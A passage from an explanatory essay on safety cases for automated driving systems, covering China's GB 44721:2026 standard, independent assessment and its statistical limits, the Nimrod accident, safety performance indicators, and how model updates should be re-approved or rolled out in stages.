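China has gone furthest in making the new approach binding national law. Its standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July, covers cars at Levels 3 and 4. It applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January, a Chinese representative told the UN working party that the national rules built on the global draft but added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). More detailed rules leave assessors less to interpret, but they can also encourage developers to train for the listed tests.

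### Can outsiders check the manufacturer's argument?

The company that wants to sell the car chooses the claims, tests and thresholds in the safety case and writes the argument. Its engineers know the car best, so an outside author would have to rely on them for most of the facts. The usual approach is to let the company write the case and have independent assessors look for flaws in it.

Confirmatory tests are of limited help with rare failures. If an assessor runs 50 tests and the car passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, far above one in 1,000. The tests are better for checking whether the manufacturer's evidence is honest and accurate. If 10% of its reported results were wrong, an assessor who repeated 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* reports that,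 after a series of certification cases in 2024, Japan introduced a similar check on carmakers in general, with sampling tests of production vehicles from April 2026.

Confirmation bias is harder to deal with, because it can affect honest people and assessors too. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades, and the independent adviser had not done its job properly. People could easily make the same assumption about a fleet of self-driving cars that has driven hundreds of millions of miles safely.

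One remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. For the closed lane, these might include cones that the wind has blown over, or a crew that has taken down its signs but is still clearing the road. Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to find defeaters with language models. This is a good use for them, since a useless suggestion wastes only a few minutes of an engineer's time. But a short list of defeaters doesn't show that the argument is sound.

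Assessors may also lack access to the driving model, or the expertise to examine it. Examining the model is harder when a carmaker buys it from a supplier. The UK has raised the idea of approving an ADS separately from the car, so that one independent audit could serve several manufacturers. But it warns in its paper (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. An assessor who can't inspect a model can still ask to run it on scenarios the developer has never seen, which requires access to a test system more than to the model's parameters.

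### Warning signs between crashes

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds while the cars are in service. Lagging indicators count harm, such as injuries, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before it, such as near misses.

In the closed-lane case, the number of times the checker intervenes would be a good leading indicator. About 200 of the 2,000 closures each week are missing from the map. If the model tries to enter one in 1,000 of those missing closures, and the checker stops most of the attempts, the checker should intervene less than once a month. If it intervenes eight times in the first month, claim 2 is almost certainly false, even if no car has entered a closed lane. The developer can then restrict the cars before anyone gets hurt.

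General indicators are easier to compare between companies but can miss such a hazard. The European Commission tested several on US recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a robotaxi alone in a closed lane would look safe by this measure because it has plenty of room ahead.

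### When an update reopens the case

Retraining can change billions of parameters, so engineers have to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. In the closed-lane example, the evidence about the map still holds because retraining doesn't affect the map. Engineers have to repeat the tests for claim 2 and the measurements for claim 3. The measurements show how often the checker stops the old model's mistakes, so they have to be repeated even if the checker hasn't changed. The only evidence for claim 3 that carries over is the proof that the checker rejects trajectories through detected cones.

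Regulators haven't settled when an update needs a new approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises an earlier UN document under which AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which any modified AI system needs re-approval before it returns to operation. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities assess how the manufacturer manages data, testing and changes to its models, without having to re-approve each update.

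The Dutch proposal would let companies release fixes quickly. If Waymo had needed a three-month approval to correct its school bus fault, it would have had to keep running the faulty version or take the cars out of service while it waited. But a good process doesn't show that a particular version is safe, and the faulty version had presumably gone through Waymo's process too. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on a set of tests and limits in advance. Updates that pass the tests and stay within the limits could go out at once, while the rest would go to the authority for approval.

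Developers can also release an update in stages, starting with a small part of the fleet. If 5% of the cars get the new version, they pass about 100 closures in the first week. If that version enters one closure in 100, developers have a 63% chance of detecting the problem that week. The cars would enter about one closure on average, compared with 20 if the whole fleet had the update. If the version enters one in 10,000, which is ten times the limit in the safety case, the chance of detecting it that week is only 1%.

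The first stage also has to last long enough to include the situations that matter. The first known event linked to Waymo's school bus fault came about a month after the release, so a two-week trial would have missed it.
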